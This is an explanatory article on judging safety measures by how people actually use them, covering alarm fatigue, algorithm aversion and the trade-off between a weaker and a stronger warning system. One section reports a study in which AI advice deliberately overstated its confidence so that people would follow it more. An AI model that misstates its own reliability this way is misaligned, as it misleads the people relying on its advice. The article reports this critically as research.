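# Measuring safety measures by how they are used, not by how they score

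## What does it mean to judge a safety measure by its use?

A safety measure is a device, program, rule or check meant to prevent harm. Examples include smoke alarms, pop-up windows that warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations, and filters that stop an AI chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon. Developers usually judge a measure by running it on a fixed set of test cases and counting how many it gets right. That count is its benchmark performance, and it doesn't show whether anybody uses the measure. A smoke alarm that passed every test does nothing for a household that took out the battery because toast kept setting it off.

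The alternative is to look at realized use, which is how far people switch a measure on, pay attention to it and act on it in ordinary work. Realized protection is the harm the measure prevents given that use. Ranking measures by realized protection may give a different order from ranking them by test score, which raises the question of whether a weaker system that people trust and use is safer than a stronger one that they ignore or bypass.

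A weaker safety system can clearly be better than a stronger one if people use only the weaker one, since a system that nobody uses prevents nothing. It is harder to say how often this happens in real cases, and whether the sensible response is to choose the weaker system or to get people to use the stronger one.

### From a test score to a prevented harm

A safety measure can score well and still fail to prevent harm. It has to be available where the danger arises, be switched on, and detect the danger. A benchmark tests only the detection. Somebody then has to notice the warning and act on it, and the action has to help. A measure that acts by itself, such as a filter that blocks a request, doesn't depend on a person responding to a warning, but people can still turn it off or go around it.

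In an invented example, a health service buys a program that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and the program catches 95 percent of them in tests. Each year the service's doctors write 1,000 prescriptions that would hurt a patient.

| Step | Share that gets through | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic has the program | 90% | 900 |
| The program is on | 80% | 720 |
| The program detects the danger | 95% | 684 |
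| The doctor notices the warning | 70% | 479 |
| The doctor changes the prescription | 60% | 287 |
| The change prevents the harm | 90% | 259 |

The program prevents only about 26 percent of the harm, even though none of these percentages looks disastrous. Its coverage, the share of relevant cases in which it is running, is 72 percent. Its response rate, the share of warnings that doctors act on, is 42 percent. With a perfect detector, the program would protect 14 more patients a year. If doctors acted on 80 percent of the warnings they noticed, instead of 60 percent, it would protect 86 more than it does now.

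An effective drug can do little good in practice when the steps needed to deliver it often fail. In *Comprehensive community effectiveness of health care*, Krause and Sauerborn (2000) followed malaria treatment through seven steps in rural Burkina Faso. Only 21 percent of people with malaria went to a health centre. Staff took a sufficient history from 31 percent of those who came and gave 69 percent a complete examination. 81 percent received the correct dosage, 91 percent bought the drugs and 68 percent took them as prescribed. The drugs were about 85 percent effective, but Krause and Sauerborn put the overall effectiveness of treatment at 3 percent.

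The seven figures multiply to about 1.9 percent, so the estimate cannot simply be their product. Multiplying them is valid only if each percentage covers just the cases that passed the previous step, and if failure at any step rules out a successful outcome. A patient may still get the right pills after a health worker takes an incomplete history. The broad lesson still holds. In the National Academies' *Maximizing the Effective Use of Antimalarial Drugs*, Peter Bloland of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention points out that raising the drugs' efficacy from 85 to 100 percent would have added less than one percentage point to the total. Krause and Sauerborn saw the most room for improvement in getting people to health centres and diagnosing them better.

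Penda Health, a clinic network in Nairobi, gave its clinicians a language model that commented on a patient's record at the click of a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda's own reviewers scored 85 of 100 sampled outputs at four or five out of five and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60 percent of visits, and reviewers noted many cases in which clinicians did not follow correct advice. When Penda rebuilt the tool, it deliberately gave up some benchmark performance, choosing speed over the stronger reasoning of slower models because advice that arrives after the decision is of little use.

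### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medicine has had words for this gap for decades, which Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, attributes to the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane. Efficacy is the extent to which a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances, and effectiveness is the extent to which it does so under the usual circumstances of care. Cochrane's third term, efficiency, compares the treatment's effect with the resources it uses. *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* distinguishes the first two by use. Efficacy concerns the people who receive a treatment, while effectiveness concerns everyone offered it, including those who never take it up. In these terms, a benchmark score measures efficacy, and realized protection is a form of effectiveness.

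Efficacy trials test a treatment under unusually favorable conditions. Researchers choose carefully diagnosed patients who are likely to follow instructions and doctors who are likely to follow the protocol, and they add their own staff. In ordinary care, doctors misdiagnose people or prescribe the treatment wrongly, and Haynes says patients typically take less than half of what doctors prescribe. He was commenting on a trial of efforts to help general practitioners detect and treat depression among elderly people in residential care. The practitioners hardly changed their prescribing, many patients refused or dropped out, and the benefit was barely detectable.

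Haynes still thought it made sense to run an efficacy trial first, because a treatment that fails under ideal conditions will surely fail under ordinary ones, and most treatments do fail at this stage. This reasoning seems sound, and it applies to other safety measures too, since an alarm that detects nothing is useless however popular it is. But ruling out measures that have no effect doesn't help us choose between two that both have some effect, when one has a larger effect in the laboratory and the other is more welcome on the ward.

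A good result in ordinary care may not last. Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues (2025) note in *Tempering implementation optimism* that effectiveness studies often come with extra money, training and monitoring, which disappear when the study ends, and that people may change their behaviour because they know they are being studied. A high rate of use in a well-supported pilot is therefore weak evidence about use two years later.

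A fair comparison also requires the same kind of evidence for both systems. In *When Pills Get a Pass and Lifestyle Treatments Don't*, Krachler, Norberg and colleagues (2026) use the term "implementation gap" for the benefit that a treatment loses between controlled trials and routine care. They object that doctors accept statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, on the basis of efficacy trials but demand proof of real-world results from health counselling programmes. They are defending a Swedish counselling programme, and their case for it relies on observational studies, but their point about double standards applies in both directions. It would be unfair to compare the strong system's test score with the popular system's field record, or the reverse.

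AI evaluation has a version of the same problem. Researchers call an AI system aligned when it behaves as its developers and users intend, and they mostly test for this by scoring a model's answers to fixed questions. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the software and instructions around it, and C is the context, including the users and whoever oversees them. For example, two clinics could use the same model and get different behaviour. One might pass a question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other adds software that makes the model ask about medical history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone cannot reveal this difference.

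Vishwarupe and colleagues also had trained coders check what eleven benchmarks score. None scored whether an answer helps the user verify it, although people can hardly respond well to advice they cannot check. In a further test on three models, an instruction to support verification raised one model to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another. These findings are good evidence of a gap in the benchmarks, but the study did not follow real users, so it cannot tell us how much harm the gap allows.

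### Scoring reach and adoption beside effect

Public health researchers have tried to include use in the score itself. The idea goes back at least to 1978. That year, according to *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*, T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization proposed measuring health coverage in stages, from the availability of a service to people's continued use of it. The best-known scheme is RE-AIM (reach, efficacy, adoption, implementation and maintenance), which Glasgow, Vogt and Boles proposed in *Evaluating the public health impact of health promotion interventions* (1999).

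Glasgow, Harden and colleagues (2019), in *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework*, give the current definitions, in which the E has become effectiveness:

- Reach is the number and share of eligible people who take part, and how well they represent the rest.
- Effectiveness is the impact on important outcomes, including harmful ones.
- Adoption is the number and share of settings and staff willing to start the programme, and again how representative they are.
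- Implementation is how faithfully staff deliver the programme, at what cost and with what changes, and how far its clients use it.
- Maintenance is whether the effects last six months or more, and whether the programme becomes routine.

For a hospital warning system, adoption would be the share of hospitals that install it, and reach would be the share of eligible patients whose care it covers. Maintenance would be whether the system is still running after the project team leaves.

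*Assessing the public health impact of health promotion initiatives*, a summary from NCCMT, a methods centre at McMaster University in Canada, describes how to combine the five dimensions. Evaluators score each dimension from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores, so a programme that scores 0.8 on all five ends up at 0.33. NCCMT adds that nobody knows the true relationship among the dimensions, and that nobody has tested the framework's validity or reliability.

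*Evaluating the impact of health promotion programs* (Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues, 2006) gives an invented comparison that shows how much the result can depend on the method. A health department is choosing between two programmes to help people stop smoking. Telephone calls attract 80 percent of the smokers referred to them but have a modest effect. Intensive group sessions with medication attract 25 percent and have a much larger effect. After deductions for uneven appeal, uneven benefit and side effects, reach times effectiveness is 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03 for the telephone calls and 0.13 × 0.60 = 0.078 for the group sessions, so the group sessions score higher even though they attract fewer smokers.

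But the telephone programme is easier for clinics to adopt and run properly, and it leads by 0.22 to 0.04 when adoption is multiplied by implementation. Glasgow and colleagues think the department would probably choose it. The first result also depends on a deduction of 0.15, made because the calls help some groups of smokers more than others. Without that deduction, the telephone programme would score about 0.14 and win on that measure too. Glasgow and colleagues concede that there is no way to prove that multiplying the scores is better than adding or weighting them. RE-AIM is perhaps most useful as a list of things to find out, though according to the 2019 review, studies report adoption and maintenance far less often than the other dimensions.

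### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

RE-AIM counts users but doesn't measure how well they use a thing. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish four cases for automation, the technology that selects information, makes decisions or controls processes for people. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, in which people stop monitoring the system or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and false alarms commonly cause it. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is, and when the danger is very rare, most warnings from even an accurate alarm will be false. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effects on the people who still work alongside the machine. It can lead to both misuse and disuse.

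Both misuse and disuse of automation have done damage. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground after its automated navigation system failed and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. It also describes paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit. If we measured use only by whether the equipment was on, the ship would score higher than the mills.

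Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They define trust as the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. In the psychological model they borrow, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on it. A survey in which staff say they trust a tool therefore can't replace a record of what they did with it.

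Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities leads to misuse, and trust that falls short leads to disuse. More trust is therefore not always better, and the weaker system that people "trust and use" may be one they trust too much.

### Three positions

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the capability, speed, money or convenience that people give up for a safety measure. It affects use because people who think they are giving up too much may switch the measure off or move to a system without it, though how often they do is an empirical question.

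One position is that a developer should accept a weaker safety measure if people will keep it on and heed it, because measures usually lose so much effectiveness after testing that differences in benchmark performance hardly matter. The malaria figures are the kind of evidence that would support this position. The case for it would be weaker if real systems differed little in how much people use them, or if heavy use were often misuse.

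The opposing view puts performance first because, as Haynes argues, a measure has to work before its use can matter. Its defenders can add that use is a poor guide to quality, since people may like a measure because it seldom interferes. The view is also stronger when dangers are rare and severe, because a weak measure that everybody uses may still miss the one case that would cause serious harm.

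The third position is that use can change. If designers, managers or regulators can raise the use of the stronger system, nobody has to settle for the weaker one. The National Academies' chapter describes a study in Ghana in which 91 percent of young children given prepacked antimalarial tablets kept to the treatment, compared with 42 percent of those given syrup, and the tablets cost about a quarter as much. Other gains have been harder to sustain. In Kenya, training for private drug sellers and a public information campaign raised appropriate use of the drug chloroquine by 62 percent in the short term, but within a year a fifth of the shops or their trained staff had turned over.

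## When does a weaker system protect more than a stronger one?

To compare two safety systems, we need a formula that covers what people do after a warning as well as how often the warning comes:

realized protection = coverage × detection rate × response rate × effect of the response − cost of false alarms

The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases that the system flags while it is running, and the effect of the response is the share of responses that prevent the harm. The response rate covers only true alarms, since acting on a false one prevents nothing. As with the malaria figures, each rate must be measured among the cases that passed the previous step. Multiplying the four rates by the number of dangerous cases gives the number of harms prevented.

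False alarms waste time and money and sometimes cause injury, and these losses have to be measured in the same unit as the harm the system is meant to prevent. Medical statisticians do this with a measure called net benefit, which *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces back to a formula by Peirce. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, all divided by the number of cases. The weight is how bad a false positive is compared with how good a true positive is, and people usually have to judge it because they can't measure it.

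Net benefit assumes that people can act on every positive result. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, adjust it for limited resources. If an intensive care unit has three free beds, it can admit only three patients, even if a program correctly identifies ten. In some fields, researchers seldom calculate even the unadjusted net benefit. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in heart surgery, most published models have no evidence that using them would improve decisions.

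### The break-even rule

Suppose that two systems cover the same cases and that responses to them work equally well. Leaving false alarms aside, the weaker system protects more when

response rate (weaker) ÷ response rate (stronger) > detection rate (stronger) ÷ detection rate (weaker)

A weaker system protects more when its response rate is proportionally higher than the stronger system's by more than its detection rate is lower. If the stronger system detects 90 percent of dangers and the weaker one 60 percent, people must act on the weaker system's true alarms more than 1.5 times as often. For example, if they act on 40 percent of the stronger system's true alarms, they must act on more than 60 percent of the weaker system's. If they act on two thirds or more of the stronger system's true alarms, the weaker system cannot protect more, because they would have to act on over 100 percent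 of its true alarms.

False alarms are harmful in themselves, and they may also lower the response rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are dangerous. System A detects 90 percent of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags 20 percent of the safe ones, producing 18 true alarms and 196 false ones. System B detects 60 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent, producing 12 true alarms and about 10 false ones. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is 8.4 percent for A and 55 percent for B.

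The result depends on how people respond. The table assumes that both systems are always running and that every response to a true alarm prevents the harm.

| How people respond | Harms A prevents | Needless interventions with A | Harms B prevents | Needless interventions with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to how often alarms are true | 1.5 | 16 | 6.6 | 5 |
| They obey every alarm | 18 | 196 | 12 | 10 |
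| They obey a system only if most of its alarms are true | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| They check every alarm and act on the true ones | 18 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

If people respond in proportion, B prevents more than four times as many harms as A. If they obey every alarm, A prevents six more harms than B but causes 186 more needless interventions, or 31 for each extra harm prevented. Even then, A is better only if preventing one harm is worth more than 31 needless interventions.

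B is weaker than A only in its detection rate. It classifies 98 percent of all cases correctly, against 80 percent for A, so a benchmark of overall accuracy would have ranked B first. Part of the reversal therefore comes from the choice of benchmark rather than from how people behave. But the reversal would still occur if B were no better than A at telling safe cases from dangerous ones. For example, B could be A with its threshold raised until it flagged 1 percent of safe cases. Under the common assumption that the scores of safe and dangerous cases follow bell curves of equal width, it would then detect about 42 percent of dangers. With proportional responses, it would prevent about 3.9 harms, still more than A's 1.5.

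How rare the danger is matters more. When dangers are common, most of A's alarms are true, so people have less reason to ignore them. If the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same and people respond to alarms in proportion to how often they are true, A protects more than B once about 28 percent of cases are dangerous.

### Do people respond in proportion?

Psychologists call this pattern probability matching. It is a poor strategy for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* gives the example of a light that is green 70 percent of the time and blue otherwise. A person who predicts green 70 percent of the time is right in 58 percent of trials, while one who always predicts green is right in 70 percent.

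Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) provided the classic evidence for matching in responses to alarms, in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They had 138 undergraduates work on a demanding task while alarms went off, with colours and cockpit sounds that signalled low, medium or high urgency. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and about 10 percent responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

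System A's alarms are true far less often than any in that experiment. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested lower rates of true alarms in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm flagged faulty containers. In every group, the alarm caught 80 percent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good ones. The groups differed only in how often faults occurred, so 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of their alarms were true. By the second block of trials, students in the 10 percent group answered about 16 percent of alarms, while those in the 70 and 90 percent groups answered nearly all of them.

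When half or fewer of the alarms were true, the group averages looked like matching, but most students did something else. Of the 35 students in those three groups, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of alarms, three answered nearly all of them and 16 answered some. Matching therefore predicts the total harm prevented reasonably well, but it describes individuals poorly. If people answered 16 percent of A's alarms instead of 8.4 percent, A would prevent 2.9 harms, still well short of B's 6.6.

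The incentives in this experiment made it sensible to ignore alarms that were usually false. Students gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they missed a fault or made a needless repair. Manzey and colleagues say that ignoring alarms can be rational in such a situation, though not with respect to safety. People may be less willing to ignore alarms if they know that a miss could kill somebody.

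### When people can tell which alarms are true

*Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* discusses one explanation for matching, which is that people keep looking for a pattern even when the outcomes are random. People who match when there is no pattern also tend to do better when there is one. In most workplaces there is something to find, because staff can look at the patient, the radar screen or the raw data.

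Manzey and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by giving 80 students a display that showed whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds away from their other work. Students checked most alarms in every group except the one in which 90 percent of alarms were true, and no student ignored nearly all the alarms. In the group in which 10 percent were true, 98 percent of decisions after an alarm were correct. The checks did slow students down, and those in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks.

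Making each check take almost twice as long changed little. Adding a third task had a larger effect, and three of the 12 students in the 10 percent group then ignored over 90 percent of alarms. The weaker system's advantage may depend on how busy people are. If they have time to check everything, A prevents 18 harms and B prevents 12, but A requires 214 checks instead of 22. At eight seconds per check, A takes 29 minutes instead of three.

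So the overall response rate can also be misleading. Staff who answer 18 of A's 214 alarms have a response rate of 8.4 percent however they choose them. If they choose at random, they prevent 1.5 harms on average, and if they choose exactly the true alarms, they prevent 18. A high override rate in a hospital is ambiguous for the same reason. A matches B in the first row of the table if staff respond to only 37 percent of A's true alarms.

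Air traffic controllers seem to be selective in this way. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47 percent were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss more true ones or respond to them more slowly. They often acted before the alert went off. This is good evidence against a universal "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms teach people to ignore true ones. But an alert adds little protection if the controller has acted before it goes off, so the finding doesn't show the alerts were useful.

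Some alarms in this field are as unreliable as system A's. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91 percent of low-altitude warnings and 62 percent of conflict alerts in en-route control were nuisance alerts. They based the estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded, so it isn't an independent test of how nuisance alerts affect responses.

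Urgency also helps people choose which alarms to answer. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation on the same alarm experiment, reports that the alarm's importance changed response rates modestly. *Combating Cry Wolf* (Fallon, 2004) found that urgent-sounding spoken alarms reduced the damage from unreliability. Yet an urgent sound helps people sort alarms only if the system can distinguish urgent dangers from others.

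However, fewer false alarms don't always make people heed alarms more often. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low, and some earlier driving-simulator studies found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. If people ignored B's alarms as often as A's, B would prevent fewer harms than A, and its remaining advantage would be fewer needless interventions.

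### How responses change over time

People have to experience false alarms before they learn to discount them. A new system may therefore start with a high response rate that later falls, so a short trial could rank A first when a long one would rank B first. In Manzey and colleagues' study, the differences between groups grew from the first block to the second, and the two blocks together took less than half an hour.

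A longer history doesn't necessarily dominate people's decisions, though. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) asked people in the UK how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather in each of ten imaginary seasons. They randomly assigned participants to accurate forecasts, forecasts with many false alarms or forecasts with many missed alarms. False alarms lowered the amount people would pay after a warning, but the probability stated in the forecast had a much larger effect. A system that gives the probability of danger with each warning may therefore keep people's attention better than the example assumes.

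Hembach-Stunden and colleagues review field studies with mixed results. Some found that people who had lived through more false tornado warnings were less likely to take shelter, while others found no clear effect for tornadoes or hurricanes. A resident of Carnation, a town with repeated false evacuation sirens, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether a siren was real, though she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* describes a flood model in which public trust rises and falls with recent forecasts. In the model, more false alarms lead to less preparation and more damage, so the best warning threshold has to balance false alarms against missed floods. Because the model assumes the cry-wolf effect, it can show the effect's consequences but not how common it is.

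### When a less accurate model gives better advice

AI researchers have derived a related result for models that advise people. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a person who sees a model's recommendation and its stated confidence, and then either accepts the recommendation or solves the problem alone. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and solving the problem alone costs λ points of effort. If the person working alone is right with probability a, it pays to accept the recommendation when the model's confidence is at least

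a − λ ÷ (1 + β)

For someone who is always right, the confidence threshold is 75 percent when effort counts as a loss of 0.5 and the penalty is 1. Below that threshold, the person disregards the model, so its accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the outcome. A model too simple to get everything right can therefore be more useful if it gives up accuracy on doubtful cases in exchange for more confident, correct answers on the others.

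Bansal and colleagues trained models for accuracy and for this team score on two synthetic datasets and four real ones, covering credit, reoffending and hospital deaths. On the hospital data, a simple model trained for the team score lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, while its expected team score rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But its observed score, based on which decisions were right, fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The observed score fell on all four real datasets with both types of model, and rose only on synthetic data. The expected score gives extra credit for confidence in the correct answer, so it can rise without more decisions being right.

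On one of the credit datasets, a model with 73 percent accuracy led to a lower expected score than the person would have had alone. Training for the team score produced a model whose advice was always too uncertain to accept, because the team did best when the person ignored it. No people took part in any of these tests, and the simulated user believes every confidence figure. The paper establishes that the most accurate model need not be the best adviser, but it offers little evidence that developers can improve real decisions by training a less accurate one.

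In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people to judge the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level from census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale and could then revise. In the first round of data, they changed their response only about half the time, although the advice was right in 78 to 90 percent of cases and they were right in 64 to 73 percent.

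The researchers used these data to model when people revise their answers and to work out how far to exaggerate the advice's confidence. They recruited 50 new participants for each task and randomly gave them either the original or the exaggerated advice. According to *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (Stanford HAI, 2022), exaggeration improved final accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points. With British participants, the gain was 8.5 points on the painting task and 1.7 on the city task.

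Vodrahalli and colleagues raised the response rate by exaggerating the advice's confidence figures, which made those figures less accurate. The recommended answers stayed the same, so the result doesn't show that less accurate answers work better. The exaggeration helped because people were underusing advice that was better than their own judgement. The "AI" was the averaged answers of earlier participants, and the study included no expert tasks and did not follow how people adapt over time. The researchers also concede that the method can mislead users, and they don't recommend it for practical use.

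A later experiment found the opposite. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group. The advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, 7.2 when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low. People with the overconfident AI followed its advice more often, including when it was wrong.

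Exaggerated confidence makes people respond more to both good and bad advice, so it should help more when the advice is usually right. This may explain the disagreement, since Li and colleagues' AI was less accurate than any of the advice in the earlier study. Vodrahalli and colleagues also saw their largest gains on the two tasks with the most accurate advice. When Li and colleagues told users about the overconfidence in a second experiment, 74 percent noticed it, up from 26 percent, but they then rejected more correct advice and their results did not significantly improve.

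### When one miss is a catastrophe

Designers of safety alarms usually accept many false alarms to miss as few dangers as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and notes that the false alarms can lead to disuse. The approach seems most reasonable when a single miss could be disastrous.

B can be the better system even when a missed case could be catastrophic. Suppose that one of the 20 dangerous cases would be a catastrophe and is as easy to detect as the rest. If people respond in proportion, the chance that A flags it and somebody acts is 90 percent of 8.4 percent, or about 8 percent, compared with 33 percent for B. B's advantage grows with the severity of the catastrophe.

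The argument for B fails if B tends to miss the catastrophic case. A simple filter might catch the common attacks but never the unusual one that does the most damage, and more trust in the filter would not help. The argument also fails if higher stakes make people take each alarm seriously. Bansal and colleagues found that the gains from training for the team score mostly shrank as the penalty for mistakes increased. When the penalty rose from 1 to 5, the gain in expected score fell from 0.066 to zero on the hospital data, although it grew from zero to 0.118 on one credit dataset.

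Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to respond to every alarm when they cannot check the alarms and misses are much worse than false alarms. Airlines commonly have such a rule for cockpit collision-avoidance alerts. In the example, if people obeyed the rule, A would again prevent more harms, 18 to 12, but all 196 needless interventions would return too. That many may be acceptable if each is a brief change of course, but hardly if each is an evacuation.

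## Why do people at work ignore or bypass accurate tools?

False alarms only partly explain why people don't use automation. People also reject tools that make fewer and smaller mistakes than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, where "algorithm" means any fixed rule or formula that turns data into a forecast.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10 percent on average. Many professionals still don't use them. In a survey of 183 clinical psychologists, only 31 percent used algorithms when making clinical predictions.

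### Losing confidence after a mistake

Dietvorst and his coauthors suspected that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of five experiments, 361 people at a university laboratory played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, based on details from their applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results. Others made 15 predictions themselves and saw how they had done, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for the next ten rounds.

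The model's predictions would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The same thing happened when participants ranked US states by airline passengers, even though people's errors on that task were almost twice as large as the model's.

Most people who saw both sets of forecasts could tell that the model's were better. Across the five experiments, 83 percent of them saw results in which the model did better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

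Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the human forecaster's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. People who had seen the model perform ended up about equally confident in both, and most people who were equally confident chose the human. An algorithm may therefore have to look clearly better than a person before people will use it.

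Participants were also more willing to choose the model over a stranger's judgement than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that this comparison is across separate experiments, but it suggests that aversion may be stronger when an algorithm would replace one's own judgement, as it often would at work. However, the participants were students and online workers with little to lose; choosing badly in the first experiment, for example, cost them about 40 cents.

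### A little control

People are less averse to using an algorithm when they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted the maths scores of 20 high-school students, as percentiles. They knew that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When they had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 percent chose the model. The share was 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and 73 percent when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

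People were more likely to choose a model when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47 percent chose a model whose forecasts they couldn't change. The share was 71 percent whether they could move the forecasts by up to 10 points or only 5, and 68 percent when the limit was 2.

People often make an algorithm's forecasts worse when they adjust them. But the participants who could make adjustments had smaller errors overall and earned more than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model. This is a clean laboratory example of a slightly weaker system doing better because people accept it. The loss in accuracy was also very small, as people who could change the forecasts by up to 2 points changed them by 1.3 points on average.

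In both experiments, people chose before they had seen how the forecasts turned out. A third experiment, with 818 people, added a round of forecasts and feedback before the choice. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm for the next round. This is encouraging, but the experiment had only two rounds of ten forecasts, so it can't show whether the effect would last for a year in an office.

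The method also suits some safety measures better than others. A pharmacist could probably shift a suggested dose by 2 percent without causing harm, but a filter that blocks weapons instructions can't serve its purpose if users can overrule half its decisions.

### Why other experiments find the opposite

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They did so without knowing how the algorithm worked.

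Logg and her coauthors measured use with a figure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 130, the weight on the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. People in these experiments still gave advice of both kinds less weight than it deserved.

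The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Most of Dietvorst's participants also chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. People may favor an algorithm until they see it fail, and then avoid it. If so, use would tend to decline over time, as it can when an alarm system gives false alarms.

How much people use an algorithm also depends on the type of choice they are given. Studies that measure weight of advice let people blend an algorithm's estimate with their own, whereas the aversion experiments mostly made them pick one or the other. When Dietvorst's team showed one group each of the model's forecasts and let them change it freely, their answers were about 8 points from the model's, compared with about 19 points for people who made their forecasts without seeing the model's.

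Expertise seems to make people rely less on algorithmic advice. *Algorithm appreciation* found that professionals who regularly made forecasts gave such advice less weight than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy. People at work usually have some expertise, have seen the tool make mistakes and are comparing it with their own judgement. All three make people less willing to use a tool, so a test on newcomers will probably overestimate how much the staff will use it.

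### Public defenders and a sentence predictor

A field experiment in American criminal courts shows that people may use a tool much less than their stated interest suggests. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders new software that predicted sentences. Public defenders represent people facing criminal charges who can't afford a lawyer, and a good prediction could, for example, help them advise a client whether to accept a plea deal. The lawyers had expressed strong interest in advance, and in tests the algorithm predicted sentences more accurately than they did.

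They hardly used the software, so the researchers could not find out whether it changed the sentences that clients received.

Low use can ruin such a study. Suppose the software shortens sentences by 10 percent when a lawyer uses it, and lawyers use it in 5 percent of cases. An intention-to-treat analysis compares all the cases of lawyers who were offered the software with all the cases of lawyers who weren't, so it would show a difference of only 0.5 percent. Detecting an effect one twentieth as large takes roughly 400 times as many cases.

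Abrams and colleagues looked for the reasons in interviews, a prediction quiz and the usage data. They found that lawyers set a high bar for new technology, partly out of habit and partly because they doubted it would help. Some distrusted the algorithm because it had less information about a case than they did. Ethical questions about its design also made some lawyers less willing to trust it.

The complaint about missing information is reasonable, since a lawyer may know things about the client or the judge that appear in no database. But the algorithm was still more accurate than the lawyers in the tests. Their extra knowledge would justify setting a prediction aside in an unusual case, but it is a weaker reason for not looking at the prediction at all.

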